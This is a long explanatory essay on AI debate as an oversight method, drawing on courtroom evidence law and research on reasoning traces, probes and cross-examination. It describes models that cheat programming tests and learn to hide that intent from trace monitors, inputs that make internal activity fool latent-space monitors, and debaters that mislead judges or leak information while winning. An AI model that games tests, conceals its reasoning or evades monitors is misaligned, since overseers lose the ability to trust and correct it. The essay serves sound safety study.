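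The Texas defence lawyers show that handing over a record is useless if the recipient doesn't open it. A model can read much faster than a lawyer, but a debater could still hide one bad result among thousands of pointless searches. Rule 34 guards against a similar trick by requiring parties to produce documents either as they ordinarily keep them or organized to match the request. A debate could require debaters who make a claim about a test to link to every run of that test.

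Compulsory disclosure can also discourage people from finding things out. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite (1985) showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that a seller who must reveal any test result may choose not to test. A debater might likewise avoid a test that it expects to go badly. This matters less in debate than in selling, because the opponent has a strong reason to run the test.

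### Reading a debater's reasoning

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In a debate, the judge normally sees only the speech that follows. A debater that has to defend the wrong answer might begin its trace by noting that the story supports the other side, which is one reason to make it show the judge the trace.

In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), the Supreme Court refused to let one side demand the opposing lawyer's notes of his interviews with witnesses, partly because it expected lawyers to stop writing things down if their opponents could read their notes. Rule 26's protection for lawyers' impressions comes from this decision.

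In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, where it learned to cheat the tests. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it read the first model's reasoning traces, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalized the first model for traces that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its traces.

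Debaters would face the same pressure if the judge read their traces during training. A debater that wrote in its trace that its answer was wrong would lose, so training would favour traces that help persuade the judge. Traces would be more candid if developers kept them from the judge and didn't use them to set the reward, just as a lawyer's notes would be more candid if nobody could use them in the case. Developers could then read a sample of the traces later to see whether they contradicted the winning debaters' arguments.

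Traces can be incomplete even without this pressure. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the trace mentioned the hint on average 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may be out of date.

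At a rate of 25%, a trace that doesn't mention the hint tells a reader very little. Suppose she initially thinks there is an even chance that the hint determined the answer, and that models never claim to have used a hint when they haven't. After reading a trace with no mention of it, she should lower that chance only to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%.

An admission would settle the matter. Traces are therefore more useful for catching a dishonest debater than for clearing an honest one.

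### Inspecting a debater's internals

A model might leave its real reasons out of the trace, but it still has to compute its answer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a form of debate that lets debaters inspect a model's computation. Alice and Bob are copies of one model and argue before a human judge. Each can question earlier versions of the other and examine them with transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a model is computing. If Alice finds signs that Bob is being deceptive, she can show them to the judge and win. This is closer to searching the factory than to requesting its documents, because Bob doesn't choose what Alice sees.

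Access of this kind can make a large difference. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI outputs, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who didn't know about the hidden objective, to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped. The teams with more access also searched the training data, which Hubinger's debaters couldn't do with transparency tools alone.

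The judge also has to understand what Alice shows her. Software can confirm that certain numbers came from Bob's network while he was speaking, but someone still has to interpret them. The FBI's hair examiners had genuine evidence but overstated what the hairs showed. One way to interpret the numbers is with a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to recognize a pattern in them. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one using Llama 3.3 70B. With its threshold set to falsely flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still considered it inadequate as a robust defence.

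Before relying on a probe, a judge would need to know its error rate in debates. The 1% false alarm rate comes from ordinary chat, and honest debaters might set off the probe more often because they are trying to persuade someone. If Bob is as likely to be deceptive as not, an alarm at the reported rates raises the probability that he is deceptive to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01), or 99%. If the probe also reacted to 30% of honest advocacy, the same alarm would raise it only to 76%.

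A debater might also learn to fool the tool. Luke Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, searched for inputs that made a model's internal activity look harmless to a monitor while it still produced harmful text. In some tests, the monitor went from catching every harmful response to catching none. The attackers had full access to the model, which a debater normally would not have. But training can also push a model toward similar evasion if its reward depends on what the monitor finds.

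Hubinger himself doubts that transparency tools would be robust against a deceptive model. He proposes building the checks into training, to prevent deception from developing rather than detect it afterwards. Baker and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since penalizing visible signs of cheating taught their model to hide them. But they penalized the model's written reasoning, and its internal computation may be harder to disguise.

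Hubinger raises two further problems with the debate version. First, his second debater has to defend the second most likely answer, so it must make arguments it doesn't believe. A rule that punished every sign of deception would punish it for doing its assigned task. Second, the debaters must learn how to inspect each other, what to look for, and that doing so can help them win. Teaching them to recognize deception seems to require examples of deceptive models, which developers would rather not create. Marks and colleagues did create a model with a hidden objective, but only to study it.

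Using identical copies helps to make the sides equal, but it is a disadvantage here. Alice and Bob have the same weights (the numbers set during training), so any lasting flaw that Alice finds in Bob is also in her. If she reports it, he can report the same flaw in her, and neither gains. The buyer exposed the van's faults because he wanted a lower price, but neither copy has such a reason to expose a flaw they share. Somebody else would have to inspect them, such as a human auditor or a separately trained model.

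## What does cross-examination add in court and in AI debate?

The toolmaker can get the factory's warehouse log through discovery, but only a witness can answer follow-up questions. Once the truck driver has told the jury that he unloaded six crates, the factory's lawyer can cross-examine him in front of them. She may use leading questions, which suggest the answer ("You never counted them, did you?").

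The driver's account could be wrong in several ways, and the cross-examiner will look for all of them. He may not have seen the crates clearly, because he was on the phone while someone else moved them. He may have made forty deliveries that week and confused two of them. He may be lying, since his employer would have to pay for lost cargo. Or the jury may have misunderstood him, if by "six crates" he meant only that the paperwork listed six.

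### Rules that stop a witness adjusting the story

Questions do less when a witness knows what everyone else has said. Suppose the toolmaker also calls the driver's assistant. Under Rule 615, the court must send him out of the room while the driver testifies if either side asks, and it may forbid anyone to tell him what he missed. The lawyer can then ask each man which door they used. If they invented the delivery, they may not have thought to agree on a door. (The rule has exceptions. A person who is a party to the case can stay throughout, and a company can usually keep one representative in the room.)

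Cross-examination is an ancient idea. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders claim they caught her with a lover under a tree. Daniel questions them separately, and they name different trees.

Rule 613 deals with a witness who has changed his story. If the driver told an insurance investigator that he delivered five crates, the lawyer can ask him about that without first showing him the investigator's notes. If she wants to put the notes in evidence, he must normally have a chance to explain or deny the statement beforehand. As the rules stood at the end of 2024, the jury could generally use such a statement only to decide whether to believe him. The statement could count as proof that there were five crates only if he had made it under oath at an earlier proceeding or deposition.

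The hearsay rules, 801 to 804, keep out many statements whose maker the jury can't watch under questioning. If the driver sends a letter saying "I delivered six crates" instead of testifying, the toolmaker can't ordinarily use it to prove the delivery. There are many exceptions. The manager's email is admissible because a party can't reasonably object that it had no chance to question its own manager. The warehouse log is admissible as a routine business record. If the driver has died, the jury can hear his earlier testimony, provided the factory had the chance and a similar reason to question him then. English civil courts instead admit hearsay and let the judge decide how much weight to give it.

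### Liars and honest mistakes

John Henry Wigmore, the leading American writer on evidence law in the early twentieth century, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Epstein (2007), in *The Great Engine That Couldn’t*, found the phrase 411 times in a database of American court decisions. The Supreme Court has relied on the idea in some important rulings. In *Perry v. Leeke* (1989), it upheld a trial judge's refusal to let a defendant consult his lawyer during a short break before his cross-examination. The Court reasoned that questioning is more likely to uncover the truth if the witness cannot pause to take advice. In *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981), it trusted cross-examination to deal with doubtful eyewitness identifications.

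Epstein thinks cross-examination can't do as much as this second use requires. Of the first 70 cases in which DNA cleared a convicted person, 61 involved a mistaken identification. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022) point out in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* that Wigmore's claim was about separating liars from people telling the truth. A mistaken eyewitness believes what she says and has nothing to hide, so she may never contradict herself.

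Psychologists can test whether cross-examination helps jurors spot mistaken witnesses by staging a crime, because they then know who did it. Gary Wells, Rod Lindsay and Tamara Ferguson (1979) had mock jurors watch the cross-examination of 24 witnesses who had identified the right person and 18 who had picked someone else. Some witnesses faced leading questions meant to bring out contradictions, and others open-ended ones. Overall, jurors could not tell the two groups of witnesses apart. Their *d′* score, which is zero when jurors believe accurate and mistaken witnesses equally often, was 0.02.

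The style of questioning seemed to matter, though. Adversarial, leading questions helped a little, with a *d′* of 0.35. At that level, jurors who believed half of the mistaken witnesses would believe about 64% of the accurate ones. Gentler, open-ended questions did harm. Their *d′* was −0.39, so the same jurors would believe only about 35% of the accurate witnesses.

Lawyers objected that experiments like this one were unrealistic. *Mock-Juror Belief of Accurate and Inaccurate Eyewitnesses* (Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor, 1989) describes an experiment that responded to this objection by filming experienced and inexperienced lawyers in a real courthouse as they questioned 16 eyewitnesses to a staged crime. The 178 students who watched the recordings believed the witnesses 69% of the time and still could not reliably tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

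Witnesses become more certain when someone tells them they picked the right person, and Lebensfeld and Smalarz studied this source of error. They showed 128 students a video of a man switching bags at an airport, and then a set of photographs. Half of the students picked the culprit. The other half saw photographs that did not include him, and picked an innocent man. An experimenter told half of each group, "Good job! You got the guy." All the students then testified on video and answered a scripted cross-examination about what the experimenter had said and whether it had affected them.

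In a new group of 128 people, each person watched four witnesses and decided whom to believe. Only half the group saw the cross-examination.

| What the witness heard | Cross-examination shown? | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 66% | 36% |
| Nothing | Yes | 75% | 30% |
| "Good job!" | No | 64% | 53% |
| "Good job!" | Yes | 72% | 61% |

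Praise made mistaken witnesses much more believable, and cross-examination did not undo this. The gap between the last two columns was 11 points with or without cross-examination. Under questioning, every praised witness disclosed the praise, and 92% eventually accepted that it might have affected their testimony. The viewers apparently didn't know how much difference such a remark can make. The witnesses were no better at judging this, since those who denied that praise had made them more certain were just as certain as those who admitted it.

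The experiment had 64 viewers in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate benefit, and a good lawyer might have used the admissions more effectively than a script did. But preparing for a real cross-examination can also do harm. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe a 1981 experiment in which mistaken witnesses who had rehearsed for hostile questions became more confident than those who hadn't.

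Questioning can also damage an accurate account. Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne (2003) took five- and six-year-olds to visit a police station and later asked them about it, first neutrally and then in the style of a cross-examination. Many of the children then changed their answers, correct ones as well as incorrect ones. A 2006 study by the same researchers found that this questioning also affected nine- and ten-year-olds, and Tim Valentine and Katie Maras (2011) found that adults changed correct answers too.

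### Questioning an earlier copy of a debater

Barnes and colleagues turned to cross-examination because dishonest debaters in their physics debates kept shifting the meaning of their words. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, so honest debaters had to be vague as well, and a judge couldn't simply punish vagueness. The procedure they adopted is roughly as follows:

1. Alice makes an argument, and the system keeps a copy of her as she was at that moment.
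2. Bob picks something she wrote and puts a question to the copy, outside the main debate.
3. The copy answers. It knows nothing about how the debate went afterwards, and it can't communicate with Alice or with other copies.
4. Bob may ask the question several times, perhaps ten, of fresh copies.
5. He decides which part of Alice's argument to attack, and may show the judge a question and its answer.

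Suppose an iceberg containing an air bubble floats in a full tub, and the air escapes. Alice says, "The iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over." Her mistake is hard to pin down because "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. More ice ends up below the waterline, so the first half of her sentence is true of the ice alone. The second half follows only if the ice and air together push aside more water than before, which they don't.

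Without cross-examination, Alice can wait to see what Bob attacks before she says what she meant. If he denies that the displacement increases, she says she meant the ice, and if he denies that the water spills over, she says she meant the whole iceberg. Bob can try to explain the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that judges did not reliably follow such explanations.

With cross-examination, Bob first asks the copy whether "displacement" counts the air below the waterline. The copy doesn't know which half he will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says that only the ice counts, Bob attacks the second half, because the ice has merely taken up space that the air used to fill. If it says that the air counts too, he attacks the first half. If Alice then switches meanings in the next round, he shows the judge what her copy said. The judge can see that the meaning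 has changed, even if she knows nothing about buoyancy.

The copy is like a witness who waits outside the courtroom, and its answer works like an earlier inconsistent statement. A court can't arrange this as neatly, because a human witness can't forget what he has heard in the meantime. When people play the debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggest using teams of two. Bob's partner leaves the room and later answers from notes made before the disputed round, and the other team wins if it can tell the partner's answer from Bob's. They had not tried this version. They say cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but give no figures for how much it improved judges' accuracy.

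Letting Bob choose which answer to show the judge could hurt an honest debater. If an honest copy misstates its meaning one time in twenty, the chance that at least one of ten copies does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Showing the judge all ten answers would largely solve this. A copy might also back down under pressure, as the children did. When Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) challenged language models with questions such as "Are you sure?", the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average and became less accurate. Those models are now obsolete, but the result is a reason to ask copies what they mean rather than whether they want to reconsider.

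### A proof too long to read

Barnes and colleagues report that, in theory, cross-examination greatly extends the problems debate can settle, from the class PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and so too long for the judge to read. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved a related result in 1991 for a judge who questions two experts who can't confer.

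For example, Alice claims that she can colour a small map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. The map has four regions that all touch one another, so any colouring she has planned must give two neighbours the same colour. If Bob asked a single copy of Alice about both of those regions, it could invent two different colours, so he asks a separate copy about each. Each copy gives the colour Alice had planned, and the two colours match. If she had planned nothing, her copies will tend to give different colours for the same region, and Bob can show the judge that instead. The judge would have to read only two answers even if the map had a billion regions.

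The argument assumes that Bob knows everything Alice knows and can predict how her copies will answer, so he knows which regions to ask about. Barnes and colleagues doubt that real debaters will always be this capable, and Bob would not be when facing an obfuscated argument.

They also worry about training. Alice's copies do best if they agree with one another and Bob can't predict them, but Bob may be a copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but can't coordinate without the other team knowing. They suspect that this game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never settle on a stable strategy. A dishonest debater might also find a way to answer evasively. Bob could show the judge those answers, but she would have to recognize that they were evasive.

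### Questions from the judge

In several of the experiments on hidden stories, judges could ask questions, as a judge does in an inquisitorial trial. This lacks the advantage of questioning copies of a debater, because the debater who answers has seen the whole debate and can choose the answer that now helps most. The judge also has to think of the right question without having read the story. Khan and colleagues found that letting judges ask questions did not make them more accurate.

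Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, asked when a person who questions a single model can rely on the outcome. Their set-up resembles consultancy. In their main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer questions it. She might ask whether Lee can attend both of his sessions. If the records show that one runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the other from 10:15 to 10:45, the claim is false.

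Only some questions count as evidence. Asking the model to explain an entry may help the organizer decide what to look at, but it earns the claim no credit. A check counts only if somebody can justify two numbers:

- *q*, the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the organizer does it correctly, whatever the model says;
- *c*, the lowest chance that she does it correctly.

The evidence score starts at 1. Each check that the claim passes multiplies it by

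1 / (1 − *c*(1 − *q*)),

and a single failure leads to rejection. The organizer accepts the claim if the score reaches 1/δ before she runs out of time, where δ is a risk of error that she chose beforehand. Zhang and colleagues prove that she will then accept a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model lies as cleverly as it can. For a true claim, they guarantee acceptance with a probability of at least the product, over all the checks, of *c* and the chance that the model answers adequately. This second guarantee requires a cooperative model, and enough time for the score to reach 1/δ.

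Suppose the schedule must satisfy 100 requirements and the organizer checks one at random each time. If the schedule has a single conflict, each check lands on a different requirement 99% of the time, so *q* is 0.99. If she does 90% of her checks correctly and wants δ to be 5%, the score must reach 20, which takes 332 passes in a row. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is then at most 0.9³³², which is practically zero. Checking every requirement twice would work better, since it takes 200 checks and she would miss a conflict at most 1% of the time.

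The method works much better when each check is powerful. To test whether a model has multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers) correctly, a person can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, five such tests keep the risk of accepting a wrong answer to 3.3% and guarantee at least a 91% chance of accepting a right one. Redoing the multiplication by hand would leave a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong answer, because the person might make a mistake. However, Zhang and colleagues assumed the figures for human reliability, and no people took part in the study.

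They did run simulations in which a second model asked the questions, without prescribed checks or a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 hard science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them. It accepted 9% when Sonnet was also told it was facing a smaller model, though the difference could be due to chance. On a harder set of 513 questions, where Sonnet simply gave its own answers, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers unchanged but only 25% of the right ones. Free questioning by a judge that doesn't understand the subject may therefore add nothing.

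### Consistent and false

The schedule checks depend on fixed records, and the colouring depends on a map the judge can see. Without such evidence to compare the answers with, questioning can test only whether an account is consistent, and a false account may still be consistent.

Unlike the map, the coin under the cup allows a consistent story on either side. Suppose it shows tails and Alice must argue for heads. Each copy of her can answer every question as it would if the coin showed heads. If Bob asks what year is stamped on the coin, they can all tell the truth. If he asks about a detail that Alice has to make up, separate copies might invent different answers, as Susanna's accusers did. But copies of one model have the same weights, so they may well invent the same detail.

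Agreement between copies of a model is also weak protection against honest error. Epstein recounts a case in which seventeen witnesses identified the same innocent man as the person who had passed bad checks. The police caught the real culprit, who looked nothing like the innocent man and differed from him in height by several inches. The witnesses could all make the same mistake without lying or matching stories. Similarly, if one copy of a model misreads a document, the others will probably misread it in the same way.

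Defenders of cross-examination can reply that a large false account is hard to keep consistent. An honest debater can look up each answer in the source, but a liar has to invent one that fits everything she has already said. If each invented detail has a 99% chance of fitting, a hundred of them will all fit only 37% of the time. Barnes and colleagues similarly argue that a dishonest debater must either settle all the details at the start, which gives the honest debater a fixed account to attack, or improvise and risk contradiction.

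Cross-examination helps against a liar whose claim commits her to many details. It helps less against one who says little, such as a debater who claims only that she saw a coin land heads. The advantage may also shrink as models improve. If each detail a liar invents has a 99.99% chance of fitting the rest of her story, she can invent a hundred and still have about a 99% chance of staying consistent.

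Questioning is more powerful when it makes a witness commit to a claim that the fact-finder can check. In 1858 Abraham Lincoln defended Duff Armstrong against a murder charge in Illinois. The main witness said he had seen the attack at night from about 150 feet away, by the light of a moon high in the sky. Lincoln had him repeat this, then produced an almanac showing that the moon had been low and close to setting. The jury acquitted Armstrong. The witness's story was consistent throughout, so without the almanac, questioning alone might well have failed to discredit him.

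Bob could do the same in an AI debate with tools by having Alice's copy commit to what her program will print for some input before the judge runs it.

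## When does true evidence mislead, and should AI debate have rules of admissibility?

Cross-examination can catch a debater who says something false or contradicts herself. But a debater can mislead a judge without doing either, by quoting true passages and leaving out what surrounds them.

In a science fiction story, a pilot named Mara flies away from a damaged space station while her crew is still aboard. The judge, who can't see the story, has to decide whether Mara went for help or deserted them. Bob is arguing for desertion, and he quotes two sentences:

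- "Mara took the last of the oxygen tanks."
- "'I'm never going back there,' she told the dockmaster."

The software finds both quotes in the story and marks them as verified. The sentence after the first quote is "They were empty, and only the depot could fill them." The sentence after the second is "He worked for the raiders, so she had practised the lie all the way in."

Say the judge starts out undecided, and thinks each quotation is four times as likely to appear in a story about desertion as in one about a rescue. Treating the two quotations as independent, she gets odds of 16 to 1 and is 94% sure that Mara deserted. That would be reasonable if somebody had picked the sentences at random, but Bob searched the whole story for them. She should ask how often a determined debater could find two such sentences in a story about a rescue. If he could do so in four out of five rescue stories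 and in every desertion story, the odds are only 1.25 to 1, and she should be 56% sure.

### Quoting the rest

Alice can respond by quoting the sentences that Bob left out. This may hurt him more than if he had quoted nothing, because the judge can see where he stopped. But Alice needs enough room for the quotes. In Michael and colleagues' debates, each side could quote up to 250 characters per turn, enough for five sentences of 50 characters. If the passage that reverses the meaning of each sentence is twice as long as the sentence, Alice needs two turns to answer one of Bob's, and Bob can quote ten more sentences in the same number of turns.

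She also has to find the right passage. The reader might learn only in the last chapter that the dockmaster worked for the raiders. Honest debaters in the story experiments often missed passages that would have settled the question. The problem is worse if the source is ten years of a company's email, which possibly neither debater has read in full.

Courts deal with partial quotation through Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the rule of completeness. When one party introduces part of a statement, the other can have the jury also hear any other part, or any other statement, that it should in fairness consider at the same time. Suppose the factory manager's email about the lathes had read, "All six are here. I mean the crates, as we haven't opened them." If the toolmaker's lawyer read out only the first sentence, the factory's lawyer could have the second read out immediately, so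 the jury wouldn't spend days relying on the first alone. Since December 2023 the rule has also covered spoken statements, and a hearsay objection can't keep the missing part out.

Debate software could similarly show a few sentences on either side of every quotation, without counting them against anyone's limit. This would have exposed both of Bob's quotations. If the last chapter reversed what a quotation suggested, Alice could be allowed to attach a passage from it to Bob's quotation and count it against his limit, which would also give him a reason to quote fairly. But she could abuse this by attaching long, irrelevant passages to use up his space, so somebody would have to decide what fairness requires, as a trial judge does.

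### True posts that suggest a false story

Complete quotations can still create a false impression when they are put together. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, tested whether language models can be misled in this way. They used Twitter posts about six news events, including the Germanwings crash of 2015, and rumours that had spread at the time. A team of cooperating models selected posts labelled as true, then reworded and ordered them to suggest one of the rumours without stating anything false. Another model, acting as a neutral analyst, read the result and gave its account of what had happened.

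On average, the eight proprietary models accepted the rumour 74.4% of the time and the six open-weight models 70.6%. The rates ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku. Another model, which reviewed the analysts' conclusions and had access to the underlying posts, still accepted the rumour more than half the time. The selection and arrangement seem to have mattered a great deal. For one event, the success rate was 77.0% with the full team but 26.8% when a single model did all the work.

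These rates may overstate how often true evidence produced a false belief. Fact-checkers had left some of the rumours unverified, so those weren't necessarily false. The posts were also reworded, and a model on the attacking team checked that they were still true. Hu and colleagues say in their abstract that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible, but their results are mixed. The open-weight models built for reasoning accepted the rumours more often, but among the proprietary models, GPT-4.1 accepted them less often than the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano (65.9% against 85.5%).

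All of these models are now old, and none was shown an opponent's reply. In a debate, Alice could reply that none of the posts connects the two events that Bob wants the judge to connect. This is easier than the reply about Mara because Alice doesn't need to find a missing passage. It would still fail with a judge who finds the suggested story more convincing than the objection.

### A correct verdict with a side effect

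A debater can also use true evidence to influence what the judge thinks about a question that isn't under debate. Holland and colleagues cite the experiment with the Twitter posts as a sign that models can exploit this kind of freedom. For a debater like the one in their bridge example, they write the overall aim as

*U* = Φ + λΨ,

where Φ measures success at the assigned task (1 for winning the debate and 0 for losing), Ψ measures whatever else the debater wants from the exchange, and λ is how much it cares about that. A strategy is "task-admissible" if the expected value of Φ stays above some threshold. Usually many strategies meet this condition, and the debater can choose the one with the highest Ψ. In the case that the paper analyses, Ψ is the number of bits of information that the judge's view of the debate gives away about a hidden yes-or-no question.

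Even a correct answer can reveal extra information. In one example, a program searches a list at random until it finds a marked entry, and any marked entry is a correct answer. If one half of the list has three times as many marked entries as the other, the answer will come from that half 75% of the time. Someone who had no idea which half had more can therefore be 75% sure after seeing the answer. A program that chose where to look could give a stronger hint while still answering correctly every time.

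In the main result, which concerns doubly-efficient debate, Alice nudges each of her probability estimates up or down by a small amount Δ, depending on the answer to the hidden question. If Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), where *d* is at least 150, she wins about as often as she would without the nudges. After *T* rounds, the information she has revealed about the answer is at least proportional to Δ²*T*, until there is nothing left to reveal.

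This is a slow way to leak information, because the amount leaked per round is proportional to Δ². The largest nudge the result covers is 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points, and at that size Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. This is a rough guide, since the theorem doesn't give the constant of proportionality. The proposed check for a consistent bias would slow the leak further. With a window of 10,000 rounds, Alice has to keep her nudges below 1/15,000 to be safe from the check, so she needs about 40 times as many rounds to reveal the same amount.

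A debater who chooses which of several true facts to mention has much more freedom than one who nudges estimates, since the opponent can't challenge a true fact as inaccurate. So the informal worry about framing may be more serious than the theorem suggests. But the theorem doesn't show that Alice can make the judge believe anything false. Her nudges depend on the true answer to the hidden question, and Ψ measures what the judge could work out from them, whether or not the judge does so.

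### What courts keep from juries

American courts can exclude true and relevant evidence because of its likely effect on the jury. Rule 403 allows this if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh the evidence's value as proof. In the lathe case, the toolmaker might want to tell the jury that the factory dismissed forty workers the week before Christmas. This is slightly relevant because it suggests that the factory was short of money, which would give it a motive to deny a delivery. But jurors might rule against the factory because they disapprove of the dismissals. The court could exclude the dismissals and let the toolmaker use a bank statement to show that the factory was short of money.

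Rule 404 limits one kind of prejudice by generally barring a party from using someone's character or past acts to show that he behaved the same way this time. If the factory's manager once lied about a shipment of timber, the toolmaker can't use that to argue that he is the sort of person who lies about shipments. The toolmaker might be able to use the same episode for another purpose, such as showing that he knew how to alter the scanner's log. If he testifies, the lawyer may also be able to ask him about the lie to help the jury decide whether to believe him. English criminal courts have admitted much more evidence of bad character since the Criminal Justice Act 2003.

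Rule 404 guards against jurors giving a person's past too much weight, or punishing him for it. In most AI debates, a debater's past should have no weight. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, evidence that the model lied in other debates counts equally against both of them, so it doesn't help the judge tell which of them is lying now. A false quotation in the current debate does help, because only one of them produced it.

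### Can people ignore what they have heard?

Jurors sometimes hear evidence before the judge has ruled on it, for instance when a witness blurts out that the defendant has been to prison. The judge usually tells them to disregard it. Many lawyers think this instruction is useless, and the appeal judge Learned Hand said that telling jurors to use evidence for only one purpose demands "a mental gymnastic" that nobody can perform.

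*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined the results of 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to ignore it did not fully remove the effect. The remaining effect was small but consistent. It was smaller when the judge gave a reason that bore on the value of the evidence, such as unreliability, and larger when the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally.

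In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), David Sklansky argues that instructions to ignore evidence work better than lawyers think. He lists 33 experiments with mock jurors, with widely varying results. In one from 1959, jurors awarded more damages after a judge told them to ignore the defendant's insurance. In one from 1973, an instruction completely removed the effect of a previous conviction. Some of the experiments compared jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who never heard the evidence. Sklansky points out that this tests whether an instruction works perfectly, not whether it works at all. Most of the experiments also left out deliberation, which seems to help because jurors remind one another what to ignore.

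More recent experiments are also mixed. Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, wrote a murder case about a shooting in a bar, in which jurors learn of an old conviction that they shouldn't have heard about. They tried to strengthen the usual instruction in four ways:

- the defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had mentioned the conviction;
- the judge explained that old convictions are less relevant;
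- jurors promised at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence;
- jurors gave advice to future jurors on how to do so.

In the first experiment, with 322 people, the chance of a vote to acquit was 48% with none of these additions and 60% with all four. In the second, with 624 people, the usual instruction made no significant difference. Hearing about the conviction made no significant difference either, so there may have been little for the instruction to undo. Jurors who got all four additions convicted less often than those who got only the usual instruction, but this was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. They also convicted less often than jurors who had never heard about the conviction. That difference could be due to chance, or the additions may have made jurors more sympathetic to the defence in general, especially since one was a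 speech by the defence lawyer.

*Who is afraid of the pink elephant?* also found no clear effect from previous convictions in experiments with 1,432 Americans. But a wiretapped confession had a strong effect, which four different interventions reduced but did not remove. *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (Pickel, Karam and Warner, 2009) found that mock jurors could ignore ordinary inadmissible evidence but had more trouble ignoring unusual inadmissible evidence.

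Jurors' desire to reach the right verdict could explain many of these results. They have good reason to ignore unreliable evidence, but a confession may be accurate even if the police broke the law to record it. In a 1997 study by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors ignored a wiretap more consistently when told it was unreliable than when told it was illegal. If this explanation is right, a judge in an AI debate should find it easier to follow rules against weak evidence than rules that exclude good evidence for some other purpose.

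### Borrowing the rules of evidence

A 2020 proposal would use evidence law as a model for AI debate. Its supporters reason that a trial is one of the few settings where people argue for high stakes, under strict limits, before a human who has to find the truth. (Parliamentary and election debates also have high stakes, but their rules are looser and they aim less at truth.) Lawyers have had a long time to learn which arguments mislead people. Developers could apply those lessons by training the debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or by having a mediator remove such arguments before the judge sees them.

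Critics of the proposal question whether the rules of evidence developed to find the truth. The rules might serve other purposes of the legal system, and the people who wrote them might have been wrong about what causes bad verdicts. Even a reader who liked the proposal warned that evidence law is specialised for questions such as whether someone committed a crime.

Supporters reply that relevant evidence is admissible by default, and that most exceptions guard against mistakes people make in weighing it. They think the legal system mostly pursues its other aims through rules that don't concern admissibility. For example, time limits on lawsuits let disputes come to an end, and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt reflects a preference for punishing too few people over punishing too many. They concede that some admissibility rules, such as the privilege that protects what clients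 tell their lawyers, hide the truth for other reasons, but say that courts interpret these rules narrowly.

This explains well what the rules are for, but it doesn't show that they work. Previous convictions are a standard example of prejudicial evidence, yet several experiments found that they made little difference to verdicts. The rules also developed around human jurors, and the judge in an AI debate may be a model with different weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques because their model judge was too easily impressed by long ones, and they could not have learned to do this from the rules of evidence.

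Developers also have an advantage over courts, which seldom find out whether a verdict was right. Developers can run thousands of debates on questions with known answers, with and without a proposed rule, and see whether the judge becomes more accurate. They could then treat evidence law as a source of ideas to test. A rule that helps on easy questions might still fail on harder ones.

### Who would do the screening?

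To apply Rule 403, a trial judge has to estimate how much an item proves and how far it might mislead. In an AI debate, a mediator that could reliably make these estimates for a hard question might not need the debate. Debaters stronger than the mediator can disguise a misleading argument as a fair one. If the mediator is as strong as the debaters, the developers have to trust it, because it could decide the outcome by choosing which passages to remove.

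A fairly accurate mediator could still do a lot of harm by removing honest evidence. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 passages are misleading, and the mediator removes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It will remove 45 misleading passages and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the passages it removes should have stayed in. One of those 95 might be the only passage that proves the right answer.

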